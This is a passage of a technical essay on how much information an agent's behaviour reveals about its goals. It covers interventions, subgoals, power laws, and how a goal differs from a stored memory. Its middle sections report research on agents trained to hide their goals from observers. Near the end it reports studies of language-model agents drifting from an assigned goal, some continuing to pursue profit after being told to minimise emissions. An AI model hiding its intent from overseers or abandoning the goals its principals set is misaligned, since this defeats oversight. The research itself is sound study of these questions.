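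Finally, an experimenter can assign the goals. This creates variation where there was none and removes a source of error that affects the other comparisons. Suppose the manager usually sends older workers to A, and older workers prefer A anyway because their lockers are there. Then a worker's location would provide information about her assignment even if she ignored it. Assigning each worker by coin toss breaks the link with age, so any difference between the two groups must come from the assignment or from chance. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes a measure based on this kind of intervention, which earlier researchers had proposed as "information flow". It replaces the observed probability of an effect given its cause with the probability of the effect when someone sets the cause from outside.

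### Influence without information

When every worker is assigned to A, goal information is zero, but only because the assignment never varies. The assignment still has a large effect on where they spend the day. If a manager reassigned one worker to B, that worker's chance of being in A would fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

Epidemiologists have met the same problem with causes of disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, observed that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause, the usual comparisons between sick and healthy people will miss it and reveal only what makes some people more susceptible than others. Pearce (2010), in *Epidemiology in a Changing World*, gives an example in which 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, however many people smoke. When half the population smokes, smoking explains about 8% of the variation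 in who gets the disease. When 90% smoke, it explains only 2%, although it now accounts for 89% of cases instead of 82%. In bits, the information that smoking provides about the disease falls from 0.068 to 0.021.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence that a cause has in the population as it stands from the influence it could have. Mutual information measures the first. For the second they suggest channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the cause could produce while the mechanism stays the same:

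C = max over P(G) of I(G; X)

Choosing the worker's goal with a fair coin achieves the maximum, so the capacity is 0.531 bits in every row of the table above, including the last. Janzing and colleagues nevertheless prefer mutual information for measuring causal strength, because capacity can depend on values of the cause that are rare or never occur. Watching a workforce that always goes to A can't establish what a worker sent to B would do. To find out, someone has to send a worker to B or already understand how workers follow orders.

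Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, make the opposite choice. They imagine a city with very few smokers in which smoking always leads to lung cancer, so smoking has little influence on the city's cancer cases but very large potential influence. They also consider a simpler remedy, giving every value of the cause equal probability, but the answer then depends on how someone lists the values. If the manager's form includes room B twice, under an old name and a new one, equal probabilities for the three entries reduce the worker's figure from 0.531 bits to 0.479, while the capacity stays at 0.531.

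A cause that looks constant sometimes varies. *Investigation of Outbreaks Complicated by Universal Exposure*, a paper on outbreaks in which every patient seems to have encountered the same source, advises investigators to ask when each person was exposed and to how much. Similarly, workers who are all ordered to go to room A may be told to arrive at different times. Their movements could then carry information about those times, but would not show how much the choice of room matters.

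### The agent or the comparison?

Is goal information a fact about an agent, or about the comparison someone has chosen to make? Philosophers of biology have had a similar argument about genes. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, defended the idea of an "actual difference maker", a cause whose variation accounts for the differences found in a particular population. In classic experiments on fruit fly eye colour, many factors could have changed the colour, but only one gene varied among the flies, so only that gene explains the differences. Waters held that this is a fact about the flies, whatever our interests. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agreed that it is a fact once someone has chosen the population. But that choice also limits which causes can count. If the flies had differed in some necessary protein instead, the protein would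 have been the difference maker.

Northcott's point also applies to goals. Suppose every worker has orders to go to A, but half of them carry a floor plan with the room labels swapped and so spend nine steps in ten in B. Seeing a worker's location once provides 0.531 bits about her floor plan and none about her goal. If the floor plans were all correct and the orders differed, it would provide 0.531 bits about her goal and none about her floor plan. If both vary independently, each by the toss of a fair coin, her location provides no information about either one alone, because a worker in room A is as likely to have gone there by mistake as on purpose. Her goal still influences every step, but an observer has to know her floor plan to learn anything about her goal from her location. The lagged information in her movements is still 0.320 bits, because each worker keeps favouring the same room.

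An agent and its surroundings determine how it would behave under each goal, P(X | G). An experimenter can discover this by changing the goal, and it stays the same whether or not other agents have different goals. Calculating how many bits of information the behaviour carries about the goal also requires a probability for each goal. The same is true of causes in general. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) uses information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect, and shows that the measure is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Algorithmic information, which applies to a single record, may not need such a distribution, but a mutual information figure means little unless its author says which goals were possible and how likely each was.

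Capacity doesn't depend on how probable each goal is, but it still depends on which goals are possible. If the building had a third room, the worker might spend nine steps in ten in the room the manager chose and divide the rest equally between the other two. The capacity would then rise from 0.531 bits to 1.016 bits, although she would follow her orders no more closely than before.

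## At which moments does behaviour reveal the goal?

The worker in the two-room example reveals her goal at a steady rate, 0.531 bits per glance, because she chooses her room again at every step. Most agents reveal their goals less evenly. Suppose she first has to walk nine steps down a corridor, which then forks left to room A and right to room B, and that she never takes a wrong turn. She knows her assignment from the start, but she walks down the corridor exactly as she would if the coin had assigned her the other room.

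| Where she is | Information she holds about her goal | Goal information in her location | Goal information in her next move, for someone who knows her location |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corridor | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| At the fork | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| In a branch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last column returns to zero because anyone who sees her in the left branch already knows where she is going. Her goal guides the whole walk, but only one of her moves depends on which goal it is.

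Many rat mazes have a central stem that the animal runs along before turning left or right. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of studies of "splitter cells", neurons in the hippocampus that fire differently on this shared stem depending on where the rat has come from or where it is going next. Nothing the rat senses or does at that moment accounts for the difference. Typically, 10% to 60% of the location-sensitive cells active on the stem fire this way. So the brain can carry information about the coming turn while the rat's behaviour shows none. It is harder to establish whether that information is about a goal. It could also be about the route, the current state of the task, or a rule such as "turn left at the end", which a rat could follow without any idea of what it will find there.

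### Relevant goal information

The last column of the table is the quantity that van Dijk and colleagues study. They start from the perception-action loop, a diagram of cause and effect in which the state of the world S_t influences the agent's action A_t, and the two together determine the next state S_{t+1}. The goal variable G that they add has an arrow to every action but none to the world, so it can affect the world only through what the agent does. The agent's policy, π(a|s,g), gives the probability of each action a in state s under goal g. The goal information in an action is then

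I(G; A_t | S_t) = H(A_t | S_t) − H(A_t | S_t, G)

This is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state, minus what remains once that person also learns the goal.

An agent could keep this at zero by ignoring its goal, but it would perform badly. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore look for the policy that minimises

I(G; A_t | S_t) − β E[U(S_t, G, A_t)]

Here U is utility, the future reward the agent can expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. β sets how much utility matters relative to information. This policy uses the least information about the goal possible for the performance it achieves, and that minimum is the relevant goal information.

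The solution has a simple form, which van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, derives:

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) e^{βU(s,g,a)} / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and p(a|s) is a default policy, which is the agent's policy in state s averaged over all its goals. (The exponent has a minus sign in the thesis, which must be a mistake because it would favour the worst actions.) The policy and the default depend on each other, so a computer has to find them by repetition. It starts with any policy and averages it over goals to get the default. For each goal, it then shifts the default towards the actions with higher utility to get a new policy. This changes what the agent will do later, which changes the utility of each action, so the computer recalculates the utilities and repeats the cycle until nothing changes.

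Suppose the correct turn at the corridor's fork is worth 1 and the wrong turn 0. Half the workers go each way, so the default is even. If β is 1.1, the worker turns the correct way 75% of the time and uses 0.19 bits about her goal. If β is 2.2, she is correct 90% of the time and uses 0.53 bits. She needs the full bit to be correct every time, so going from 90% to 100% takes nearly half the information.

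### Six rooms

Van Dijk and colleagues tried the method on a grid divided by walls into six rooms, with doorways between them. The agent's goal is to reach a particular cell, which is equally likely to be any cell in the rooms. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall has no effect. It receives a reward of 1 on arrival, and each move after the first multiplies the reward's value by 0.9, so a goal ten moves away is worth about 0.39.

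The trade-off resembles the one at the fork. The agent achieves close to 90% of the maximum utility with about half the goal information that optimal behaviour uses. An agent can do fairly well without consulting its goal at all, just as a worker who ignores her assignment still turns the right way half the time, so the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. But the result shows that an agent can be competent while its individual moves reveal rather little about its goal.

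Van Dijk and colleagues also mapped the goal information in each cell for the best-performing policy. If a policy always takes the same action for a given cell and goal, the goal information in a cell is the entropy of the moves that agents make from it. This is 2 bits, the maximum, if agents leave equally often in all four directions, and 0.29 bits if 19 in 20 leave in one direction and the rest in one other.

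Central cells have high values on the map because the goal could be on any side. Remote cells have low values because the goal usually lies in one direction. Van Dijk's thesis adds that an agent in an outer cell is mostly on its way to a goal nearby, so it seldom turns back towards the centre. Beside a wall, fewer moves are useful. In a doorway only two are, which limits the goal information there to 1 bit, and many doorways have less than the cells next to them. The local peaks come in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and especially where routes to different doorways cross. The agent tends to travel from one peak to the next. (The same work uses the arrival of *new* goal information to locate subgoals.)

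Van Dijk studied a larger grid in which the agent loses one unit of reward with each move. Specifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, enough to pick one cell out of nearly 700, but choosing the best move takes only 1.06 bits about the goal on average. In van Dijk's picture, a lasting memory stores the full goal, and a small working memory holds only the part that matters for the current move. Goal information measured at a single step could therefore be about a ninth of what the agent knows about its goal, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

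All these values are for an agent that uses as little goal information as it can. This is an assumption, and results from a grid world can't show that evolution favours such agents, so a real animal may reveal its goal sooner than it has to.

### Keeping options open and hiding the goal

When several moves are equally good, the economical agent picks the one that suits the most goals. If going north is right for every goal and going east is right for only some, it goes north. Van Dijk and colleagues interpret this in two ways. First, it keeps the agent's options open, because if the goal changed halfway, the moves already made would be more likely to suit the new goal too. They call this "least commitment", after a computer planning method that postpones decisions. Second, it conceals the goal from an onlooker, because an action that suits every goal doesn't help to tell them apart.

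In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained some agents to reveal their goal and others to hide it. The agents moved on a five-by-five grid, with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. Some got a small bonus for goal information in their actions, some got a small penalty for it, and some got neither. From the middle of the bottom row, six moves from either corner, an agent trained with the penalty goes up four times whatever its goal is, and turns only when it has to. An agent trained with the bonus turns left or right on its first move. Both take a shortest path, so hiding the goal doesn't make the route longer. Agents trained with neither incentive mixed the two styles in a way that depended on chance differences in training.

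This is good evidence that the timing of goal information is a poor measure of how strongly an agent pursues its goal. The two agents have the same goals and are equally successful, but an observer gets the one bit of information about the goal on the first move from one agent and has to wait until the fifth move with the other. The delay matters to anyone who needs the information. Strouse and colleagues trained a second agent that had to work out the goal by watching the first, and it took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the first agent was hiding it than when the first agent was signalling it.

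Agents may also take a detour to conceal their goal. In another of their games, each door has its own key, and a master key that opens both lies on a longer route. For about half of the starting positions, agents with the penalty fetched the master key, whereas agents without it never did. An agent that can accept longer delays can hide more. *Anonymous Stochastic Routing* (2019) summarises a result by Tsitsiklis and Xu that, for agents with perfect control of their movements and the best strategy, the chance that an adversary predicts the goal is inversely proportional to the delay allowed. Other requirements limit how much an agent can hide. The agent in *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) must hide its intent from an adversary while staying within a set distance of a path that depends on that intent.

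An agent that delays revealing a goal may not have chosen one yet. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) shows that postponing a choice can be optimal when the value of the options is uncertain, and notes that fruit flies, desert locusts, zebrafish and mice all delay choices between places while they gather information. A mouse in a corridor looks the same whether or not it has decided where to go, and its movements contain no goal information in either case. Brain recordings might help tell the two cases apart, because if activity in the corridor already predicts the turn, something has been settled before the fork.

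### Long silences and sudden jumps

Computer scientists who design environments to make goals easy to recognise use a measure called "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. For Strouse and colleagues' agents starting in the middle of the bottom row, it is four with the penalty and zero with the bonus. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it by changing the environment, for example by blocking or unblocking cells, so how long a goal can stay hidden depends on the environment as well as on the agent.

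Some information about a goal never shows in behaviour, however long the agent is observed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, a trajectory can reveal at most 1 bit. They call this loss aliasing and separate it from the loss that occurs when different behaviours produce outcomes that look alike. In their simulations of single choices with five possible goals, there were 2.32 bits to learn. On average, the outcome revealed 0.50 bits, aliasing hid 0.14, and noise in the outcomes of actions hid the remaining 1.69.

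Averaging can hide these jumps. Suppose a large group of workers set off down the corridor from different distances, so that at each step a tenth of those still in the corridor are at the fork. Each worker's moves contain no goal information except at the fork, where her move contains 1 bit. But if we average over the group at each step, we get 0.1 bits at step 1, 0.039 at step 10 and 0.005 at step 30, a smooth exponential decline that halves about every 6.6 steps. Every worker keeps her assignment all day. The curve reflects how far from the fork the workers started, though it could be mistaken for a sign that they were gradually forgetting or abandoning their assignments.

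If we line up the same records by each worker's arrival at the fork instead of by clock time, the decline becomes a single spike of 1 bit. The map of the six rooms similarly avoids the problem by giving each cell its own value.

It is also possible to put a number on a single moment. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, write goal information as the average of

Σ_a π(a|s,g) log₂ [π(a|s,g) / p(a|s)]

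over the states and goals that occur. The sum measures how far the agent's policy in one state, under one goal, departs from its default. In the corridor it is zero, and at the fork it is log₂ (1/0.5), or 1 bit. Goyal and colleagues call the places where it is large "decision states". In a T-shaped maze, every cell lies on the way to some goal, but only the junction is a decision state.

Training agents to depend on their goals as little as possible elsewhere helped them cope with unfamiliar mazes. After practising on two rooms, these agents solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while agents trained without the restriction solved fewer than half. The restriction applies to an internal signal through which the goal influences the action. That signal always contains at least as much information about the goal as the action does, so it can carry goal information even when the action reveals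 none.

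## How long does information about subgoals last compared with the top-level goal?

An agent usually pursues a distant goal through a series of nearer ones. To get to work, a commuter has to reach the station, board the right train and get off at the right stop. Each of these steps is a subgoal, which she pursues for the sake of a further goal and drops once the step is done. She stops caring about the train when she gets off it, but throughout the journey she wants to get to work. This suggests that information about higher goals lasts longer than information about their subgoals.

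Suppose the worker's employer has two buildings, North and South, each with rooms A and B. Head office chooses her building, which represents her final goal, and a supervisor chooses her room, which represents a subgoal. At each step, the building order switches with probability 0.001 and the room order independently switches with probability 0.05, so they last 1,000 and 20 steps on average. The worker always obeys both orders, and an observer sees exactly where she is.

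Each order is a two-state Markov chain, so information about it eventually fades exponentially. An order that switches with probability p per step is the same after t steps with probability

q = ½(1 + (1 − 2p)^t)

and its lagged information is 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. Because the orders are independent, the lagged information in her full location is the sum of the two:

| Lag | Building (final goal) | Room (subgoal) | Full location |
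|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.99 bits | 0.71 bits | 1.70 bits |
| 5 | 0.95 bits | 0.27 bits | 1.22 bits |
| 20 | 0.86 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.87 bits |
| 50 | 0.72 bits | 0.00002 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 500 | 0.10 bits | effectively zero | 0.10 bits |

The total falls by 1.13 bits in the first 20 steps, mostly because information about the room disappears, and by only 0.15 bits in the next 30. At long lags, information about the room halves about every 3 steps, and information about the building halves about every 173.

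A final goal usually influences which subgoals come up, although neither order affects the other in this example. Suppose head office chooses a task, either repairs or cleaning, instead of a building. The supervisor then picks each new room to suit the task, choosing room A nine times in ten for repairs and one time in ten for cleaning. If the two tasks are equally common, successive room orders for the same task share 0.320 bits, just as two glimpses of the worker did under a permanent assignment. A subgoal may therefore last 20 steps and still carry information about the final goal that is useful hundreds of steps later.

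### Finding subgoals from information

In the two-building example, we know in advance which order is the subgoal. Van Dijk and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't require this: an agent reaches a subgoal when its actions begin to depend on something new about the goal. They give the example of a bee flying out to feed. At first it only has to consider which patch of flowers to head for, and it doesn't have to choose a flower until it gets there. If there are four patches of eight flowers, all equally likely, the bee's direction on leaving the hive gives 2 bits of information about its goal. The rest of the flight to the patch adds no information, and the bee's movements within the patch give the other 3 bits. Arriving at the patch is a subgoal because the choice of flower starts to affect the bee's actions there.

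The measure is the new goal information in an action:

I(G; A_t | A_0, …, A_{t−1}, s_t) = H(G | A_0, …, A_{t−1}, s_t) − H(G | A_0, …, A_t, s_t)

This is again the goal information in an action, but for someone who knows all the agent's earlier actions as well as its current state s_t.

The new goal information in an action can be much less than the total. Suppose workers always walk straight across a crossroads and are equally likely to be going in any of four directions. If an observer knows only that a worker is at the crossroads, the worker's next step gives 2 bits about where she is going. If the observer also saw her previous step, the next one adds nothing, because the previous step already showed her direction.

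Van Dijk and colleagues mapped new goal information in their grid of six rooms, averaging over sequences of up to five steps. Some cells had nearly equal total goal information but clearly different amounts of new information. The largest transitions were at doorways and corners.

Van Dijk's thesis adds a measure of goal information that the agent can discard:

I(G; E_{t−1} | A_t, s_t)

E_{t−1} is all the agent's earlier states and actions. The quantity is large when those earlier moves depended on features of the goal that no longer affect what the agent does. Both measures are high at a doorway. Before the doorway, the agent needs to know only that its goal is in another room and which door to take. In the doorway, it can forget which door it needed, but it must now consider where in the next room the goal lies. The thesis also finds a second type of subgoal where routes to different doorways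 cross. New information peaks there too, because the agent must commit to a door, but the information it can discard does not.

So the agent uses information about which door to take only from the crossing point to the doorway, although the full goal stays in its long-term memory throughout. The subgoal here is a part of the final goal that matters for a while, rather than a separate variable as in the two-building example.

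Another experiment in the thesis shows how a higher level can emerge from a long list of goals. Van Dijk restricted the agent's information about its goal to a few values, so that each value covered a group of target cells. The best groups tended to follow the walls. In worlds with four, six and nine rooms, the agent made the fullest use of this capacity when the number of values matched the number of rooms. In a world with six rooms of unequal size, seven values worked better, because the seventh allowed the largest room to be split in two. Knowing which room to head for would guide the agent for most of a long journey, while the exact cell would matter only at the end. But the agent could discard the choice of room first, on arriving there, so higher-level information can be used for longer even though the agent stops needing it sooner.

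Van Dijk and Polani developed the approach in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011). They consider a family of tasks that have different rewards but share a transition graph, so the same moves lead to the same places in every task. They treat the states where new goal information comes into use as subgoals, and use them to build a hierarchical policy automatically. The policy consists of "options", which are stretches of behaviour, such as walking to the north door, that the agent can choose as single units. Van Dijk's thesis points out that a goal in such a family is a label for a reward function, so it doesn't have to be a place. It could be getting away from something or collecting more food than before.

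Subgoals defined in this way depend on which goals are possible. If we removed every goal beyond a certain doorway, agents would have no reason to go through it, and the doorway would stop being a subgoal even though the layout had not changed.

### Many levels and power laws

Two levels with very different lifetimes give a curve with one bend. With many levels, the bends can merge into a power law, in which each doubling of the lag removes the same fraction of the remaining information. Lin and Tegmark show how this happens in a recursive grammar, a set of rules that generates a sequence by repeatedly replacing each symbol with q new ones, whose probabilities depend on the symbol they replace. A sequence that starts as one symbol has q^u symbols after u rounds.

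Lin and Tegmark were writing about language, but the symbols could also represent goals. The first symbol would be a final goal for the whole period, the symbols it produces would be subgoals for parts of that period, and the last row would be individual actions.

Take two symbols in the last row that are τ places apart. Their nearest common ancestor is typically about log_q τ rounds back, so the path up from one symbol to that ancestor and down to the other has about

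Δ ≈ 2 log_q τ

links. Each link acts like one step of a Markov chain, so the information falls exponentially with the length of the path, in proportion to q^(−γΔ). The constant γ depends on how closely new symbols resemble the ones they replace. Substituting for Δ gives

I ∝ q^(−γΔ) = q^(−2γ log_q τ) = τ^(−2γ)

Information decays exponentially with the length of the path. Because that length grows only as the logarithm of the separation in the sequence, information decays as a power law in the separation.

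For example, suppose each symbol produces two new ones, and each new symbol differs from its parent with probability 0.05, the same as the probability that the worker's room order switches in one step. Doubling the separation adds two links to the path, which eventually multiplies the information by about 0.66. For typical pairs of symbols:

| Separation | Links in the path | Information, grammar | Information, room order |
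|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 32 | 10 | 0.090 bits | 0.0009 bits |
| 1,024 | 20 | 0.011 bits | effectively zero |
| 1,048,576 | 40 | 0.0002 bits | effectively zero |

Some pairs of symbols share less information than you would expect from the distance between them. For example, two neighbours on either side of the midpoint have only the first symbol as a common ancestor.

Lin and Tegmark also derive this tree from a simplified model of an LSTM, a neural network with several layers of memory. Each layer keeps its state for a fixed time, then takes a new state that depends on the layer above. If each layer keeps its state q times as long as the layer below it, the model gives the same tree as the grammar once the steps at which nothing changes are left out. A person whose yearly aims shape her monthly ones, which shape her weekly ones, would roughly fit this description.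 But a finite number of layers can sustain a power law only up to some lag. When Lin and Tegmark trained a three-layer LSTM on Wikipedia, the text it generated followed a rough power law but had much less information at long separations than the original.

A mixture of unrelated timescales can produce a power law, so a power law does not prove that there is a hierarchy. Suppose a camera records a worker's posture, mood, coat and hairstyle, and other features that change even more slowly, all varying independently. Each feature lasts ten times as long as the one before and contributes half as much information. At any lag, only the features that last longer than that lag still contribute much, so each tenfold increase in the lag roughly halves the total information. This is close to a power law with an exponent of −0.30, even though none of the features controls any other.

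A genuine hierarchy doesn't have to involve goals either. Lin and Tegmark compare their grammar to turbulence, in which large vortices create smaller ones, and they find a rough power law in the sequence of a human chromosome. A hierarchy can also exist without a power law, since some grammars of the same general class produce only exponential decay. In theory, a Markov chain with a memory of 1,000 steps could fit the curves Lin and Tegmark measured, but even with only four symbols it would need more than 10^602 parameters. The same cautions apply to the power laws researchers have found in the behaviour of flies.

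### When higher goals don't last longer

A subgoal shared by every final goal gives no information about which final goal the agent is pursuing, however long the subgoal lasts. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, tested a program on simulated cooks preparing meals of up to three courses. There were more than 1,000 possible meals, and many began with the same long series of actions. The program contained a description of how each dish breaks down into smaller tasks. Its top prediction of the meal was right 10.5% of the time after processing the first 20% of a cook's actions, and 75.5% of the time after 60%.

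The program also started poorly because it considered at most five candidate meals and often left out the right one. But its results on a second set of tasks, called Monroe, support the view that shared actions were part of the cause. Most Monroe goals lead to different actions almost immediately, and the program was always right once it had seen 30% of the actions.

A long subgoal can also outlast the final goal that led to it. A law student might keep changing her mind between becoming a judge and becoming a politician, but stay on the course because a law degree would help with either. If each week her ambition switches with probability 0.05 and her subject switches between law and history with probability 0.001, the columns of the first table change places. After 50 weeks, her current subject still gives 0.72 bits about the one she started with, while her current ambition gives almost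 no information about her original one. An observer who assumed that the slower variable was the higher goal would mistake her subgoal for her final goal.

People can abandon a final goal and continue with its subgoals. Suppose head office cancels a repair while a worker is on her way to fetch the tools. If nobody tells her, she will keep going, and her route will still carry information about the cancelled repair.

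*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) studied how far agents depart from an assigned goal. They drifted more when they first spent a phase on an instrumental goal, one that serves a further goal, and then had to switch. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token (a word or piece of a word). Drift scores were low, which suggests that the amount of intervening text was not the main cause. Scores were higher when the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. They concluded that agents were largely continuing patterns in the conversation. If so, an old subgoal may continue to shape behaviour because traces of it remain in the transcript.

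*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested a complete reversal of goals. For 15 steps, an agent had instructions to maximise profit. The researchers then edited the instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, and ran the agent for ten more steps with its earlier actions still in view. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, and model families differed greatly in how far they drifted. In both phases the researchers also pressured the agent to abandon its current goal, so agents that kept pursuing profit in the second phase may have been responding to that pressure as well as to their own earlier actions.

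### Recovering goals at several levels from behaviour

In these examples, someone already knew the goals or had assigned them. To find goals from behaviour alone, researchers often use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain an agent's actions. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes versions with several intentions or subgoals as one of the most notable recent advances in this field, but says they are often very hard to fit because this requires working out both the rewards behind each intention and which intention was active at each moment.

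Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, applied such a method to ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth. The method found three intentions, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. In unlabelled recordings of a robot arm under human control, it found four: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling.

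Unlike the worker's orders, these intentions can switch with a probability that varies. In a simulation by Sheng and colleagues, an agent became more likely to give up on its target each time it met a barrier, and the method tracked this change better than one that ignored history. How long a subgoal lasts may therefore depend on what has happened so far, such as whether a mouse has just had a drink.

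However, the method recovers a flat list of intentions rather than a hierarchy, so it can separate grasping from carrying but doesn't identify the larger aim that both serve. The segment lengths are also weak evidence about how long an intention naturally lasts, because they depend partly on the researchers' choices. For the mice, the researchers added a penalty for rapid switching, which favours longer segments. For the robot arm, allowing more intentions kept improving the predictions, but with five or more, some segments captured only brief adjustments of the gripper.

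*HiMaCon* (2025) comes closer to recovering several levels. It trains a system on unlabelled robot recordings to predict the state at the end of the current stretch of behaviour. A stretch lasts as long as the system's internal description of the behaviour stays similar enough. A strict similarity threshold yields short subgoals, and a looser one yields longer subgoals that contain several short ones. Because the design builds in this range of timescales, the result can't show that the person controlling the robot was thinking in the same levels.

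*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's lasting preferences from its goal on a single trip. Its simulated pedestrians have fixed preferences among six types of destination. On each trip, a pedestrian picks a type and then a particular place of that type, skipping any it believes is closed. A program estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten of its other trips, then combines them with the path so far to predict the current destination. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a liking for another type of place, the predicted destinations shifted towards that type.

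To learn this, the program needed the pedestrians' true preferences, beliefs and destinations, which the simulator provides but recordings of real people do not. The simulator also keeps each pedestrian's preferences fixed and draws a new destination for every trip, which guarantees that the higher-level preferences last longer. The experiment therefore tests only whether a program can separate preferences from destinations.

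## How can a goal be told from a stored memory?

If a worker's movements in the afternoon still depend on the morning's coin toss, something must have stored the result. A goal resembles a memory in this way, but a diary also stores information for a long time, and its entries aren't goals. One way to tell goals from records is to ask which outside events an inner state shares information with. A record, such as a diary entry, shares information with earlier events outside the agent, while a goal shares information with later ones that it helps to bring about.

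### A film run backwards

Lagged information can't show this difference, because mutual information is symmetric and so stays the same if time is reversed. For example, a watchman might always walk through three rooms in the order A, B, C, A, and be equally likely to start in any of them. A film of him played backwards would show him going round the other way, so anyone could tell the two films apart. But in either film, anyone who knows his room at one step can work out his room at any other step. Lagged information is therefore log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits, at every lag in both films. Past-future information doesn't change either, because reversing a film only swaps the past with the future.

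To find an asymmetry, we have to compare a variable inside the agent with one outside it. Let M_t be an inner state at time t, and let E be an outside event that happens k steps earlier or later. The two quantities to compare are

I(M_t; E_{t−k}) and I(M_t; E_{t+k})

and these can differ. Suppose the worker carries a note that names today's assigned room, and each evening she copies that day's assignment into a diary. (We can count both as part of her inner state, since they do the work that her memory would otherwise do.) The manager tosses a fresh coin every morning. Yesterday's diary entry then gives 0.531 bits about where a visitor would have seen her yesterday and nothing about where a visitor will see her today. Today's note gives nothing about yesterday and 0.531 bits about today.

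### Why correlation with the future is not enough

This comparison works only because the coin tosses are independent. If the manager instead repeats yesterday's assignment nine times in ten, the room in the diary will match the worker's room today 82% of the time. The diary entry now gives 0.320 bits about today's room, although she uses the diary exactly as before.

Forecasts are a more serious problem, because they can match later events better than most goals do. Hartle (1997), in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, defines a record as anything in the present that matches another event, past or future, with near certainty. By this definition, a table of the lunar eclipses of 2010 was as much a record in 1997 as a table of the eclipses of the year 1000. The table for 2010 shares a great deal of information with the later eclipses, but it does not influence them.

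The remedy is to change the inner state and see whether the later events change too. If someone rubs out yesterday's diary entry and writes in the other room, the worker spends today where she would have spent it anyway. If someone does the same to today's note before she reads it, she goes to the other room. With the lazy manager, the figures for a single glance at the worker are:

| | Glance yesterday | Glance today | Glance today, after someone rewrites the entry or note by coin toss |
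|---|---|---|---|
| Diary entry for yesterday | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits | 0 bits |
| Note for today | 0.320 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

The first two columns are mirror images, and only the intervention in the last column shows that she acts on the note and not on the diary.

The test can give the wrong answer if the experimenter changes the wrong thing. If the worker has already memorised her note, altering the paper at noon does nothing, because her behaviour now depends on the copy in her memory. The result also depends on which later event we look at. If room B is locked, the note may not affect which room she ends up in, but it still affects which door she tries.

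An inner state can also drive one later event and only predict another. Suppose a canteen cook reads the rota and writes the worker's room on a pad so that he can bring her coffee. The note carries 0.531 bits of information about where she will be. Altering it would send the cook to the wrong room without changing where the worker goes, so the note drives only his movements.

Some forecasts cause the events they predict. If customers believe that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. That belief passes the test, although none of them wants the bank to fail. The test therefore rules out records and forecasts that don't affect what happens, but a state can pass without being a goal, as the tilt of the marble's tray does.

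### States that store the past and steer the future

Whether earlier events set a state and whether the state drives later ones are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Drives later events | Does not drive them |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier outside events set it | Today's note, a remembered instruction, a map used in planning | A diary nobody consults, a crater on the moon |
| They did not set it | A room the worker picks by tossing a coin in her head | A random doodle in the margin of the diary |

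Most goals probably belong in the top left box. People get their goals from instructions, promises and past experience, so a goal usually carries information about the past as well. The proposal can therefore only require a goal to affect the future in a way that a mere record doesn't.

A map is harder to tell from a goal than a remembered instruction is. It records what the building was like when someone mapped it, but altering it changes where the worker goes. If an experimenter swaps the room labels on her floor plan, she heads for the wrong room, just as she would if the experimenter had altered her note. At that moment, the test doesn't distinguish the map from the goal.

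The difference may appear later, when she discovers a mistake. Suppose the doors have signs, and after each step she has an even chance of noticing them and correcting her plan. An experimenter who knows her assignment tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels. At her first step, her location gives 0.531 bits about whether the labels were swapped. This falls to 0.147 bits at the second step, 0.047 at the third and 0.001 at the sixth. If the experimenter instead tosses a coin to decide what her note says, her location gives 0.531 bits about the result at every step, because the signs give her no reason to change the note.

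An error in an agent's map can lose its influence as the agent learns, while a change to its goal keeps its influence for as long as the agent keeps the goal. This difference usefully connects lasting information with goals, but it depends on the agent being able to find its mistakes. If the doors in a building have no signs, a false floor plan can mislead a worker all day. And if she phones her manager every hour to check her assignment, an altered note of that assignment will soon lose its influence too.

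### Directed information

The intervention changes one state at a time. Researchers who want to measure influence over a long exchange, in which an agent and its surroundings keep affecting each other, often use directed information instead. James Massey introduced this quantity in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko on two-way communication. For two sequences X and Y, in which X_i comes just before Y_i, it is

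I(X_{1:n} → Y_{1:n}) = Σ I(X_{1:i}; Y_i | Y_{1:i−1})

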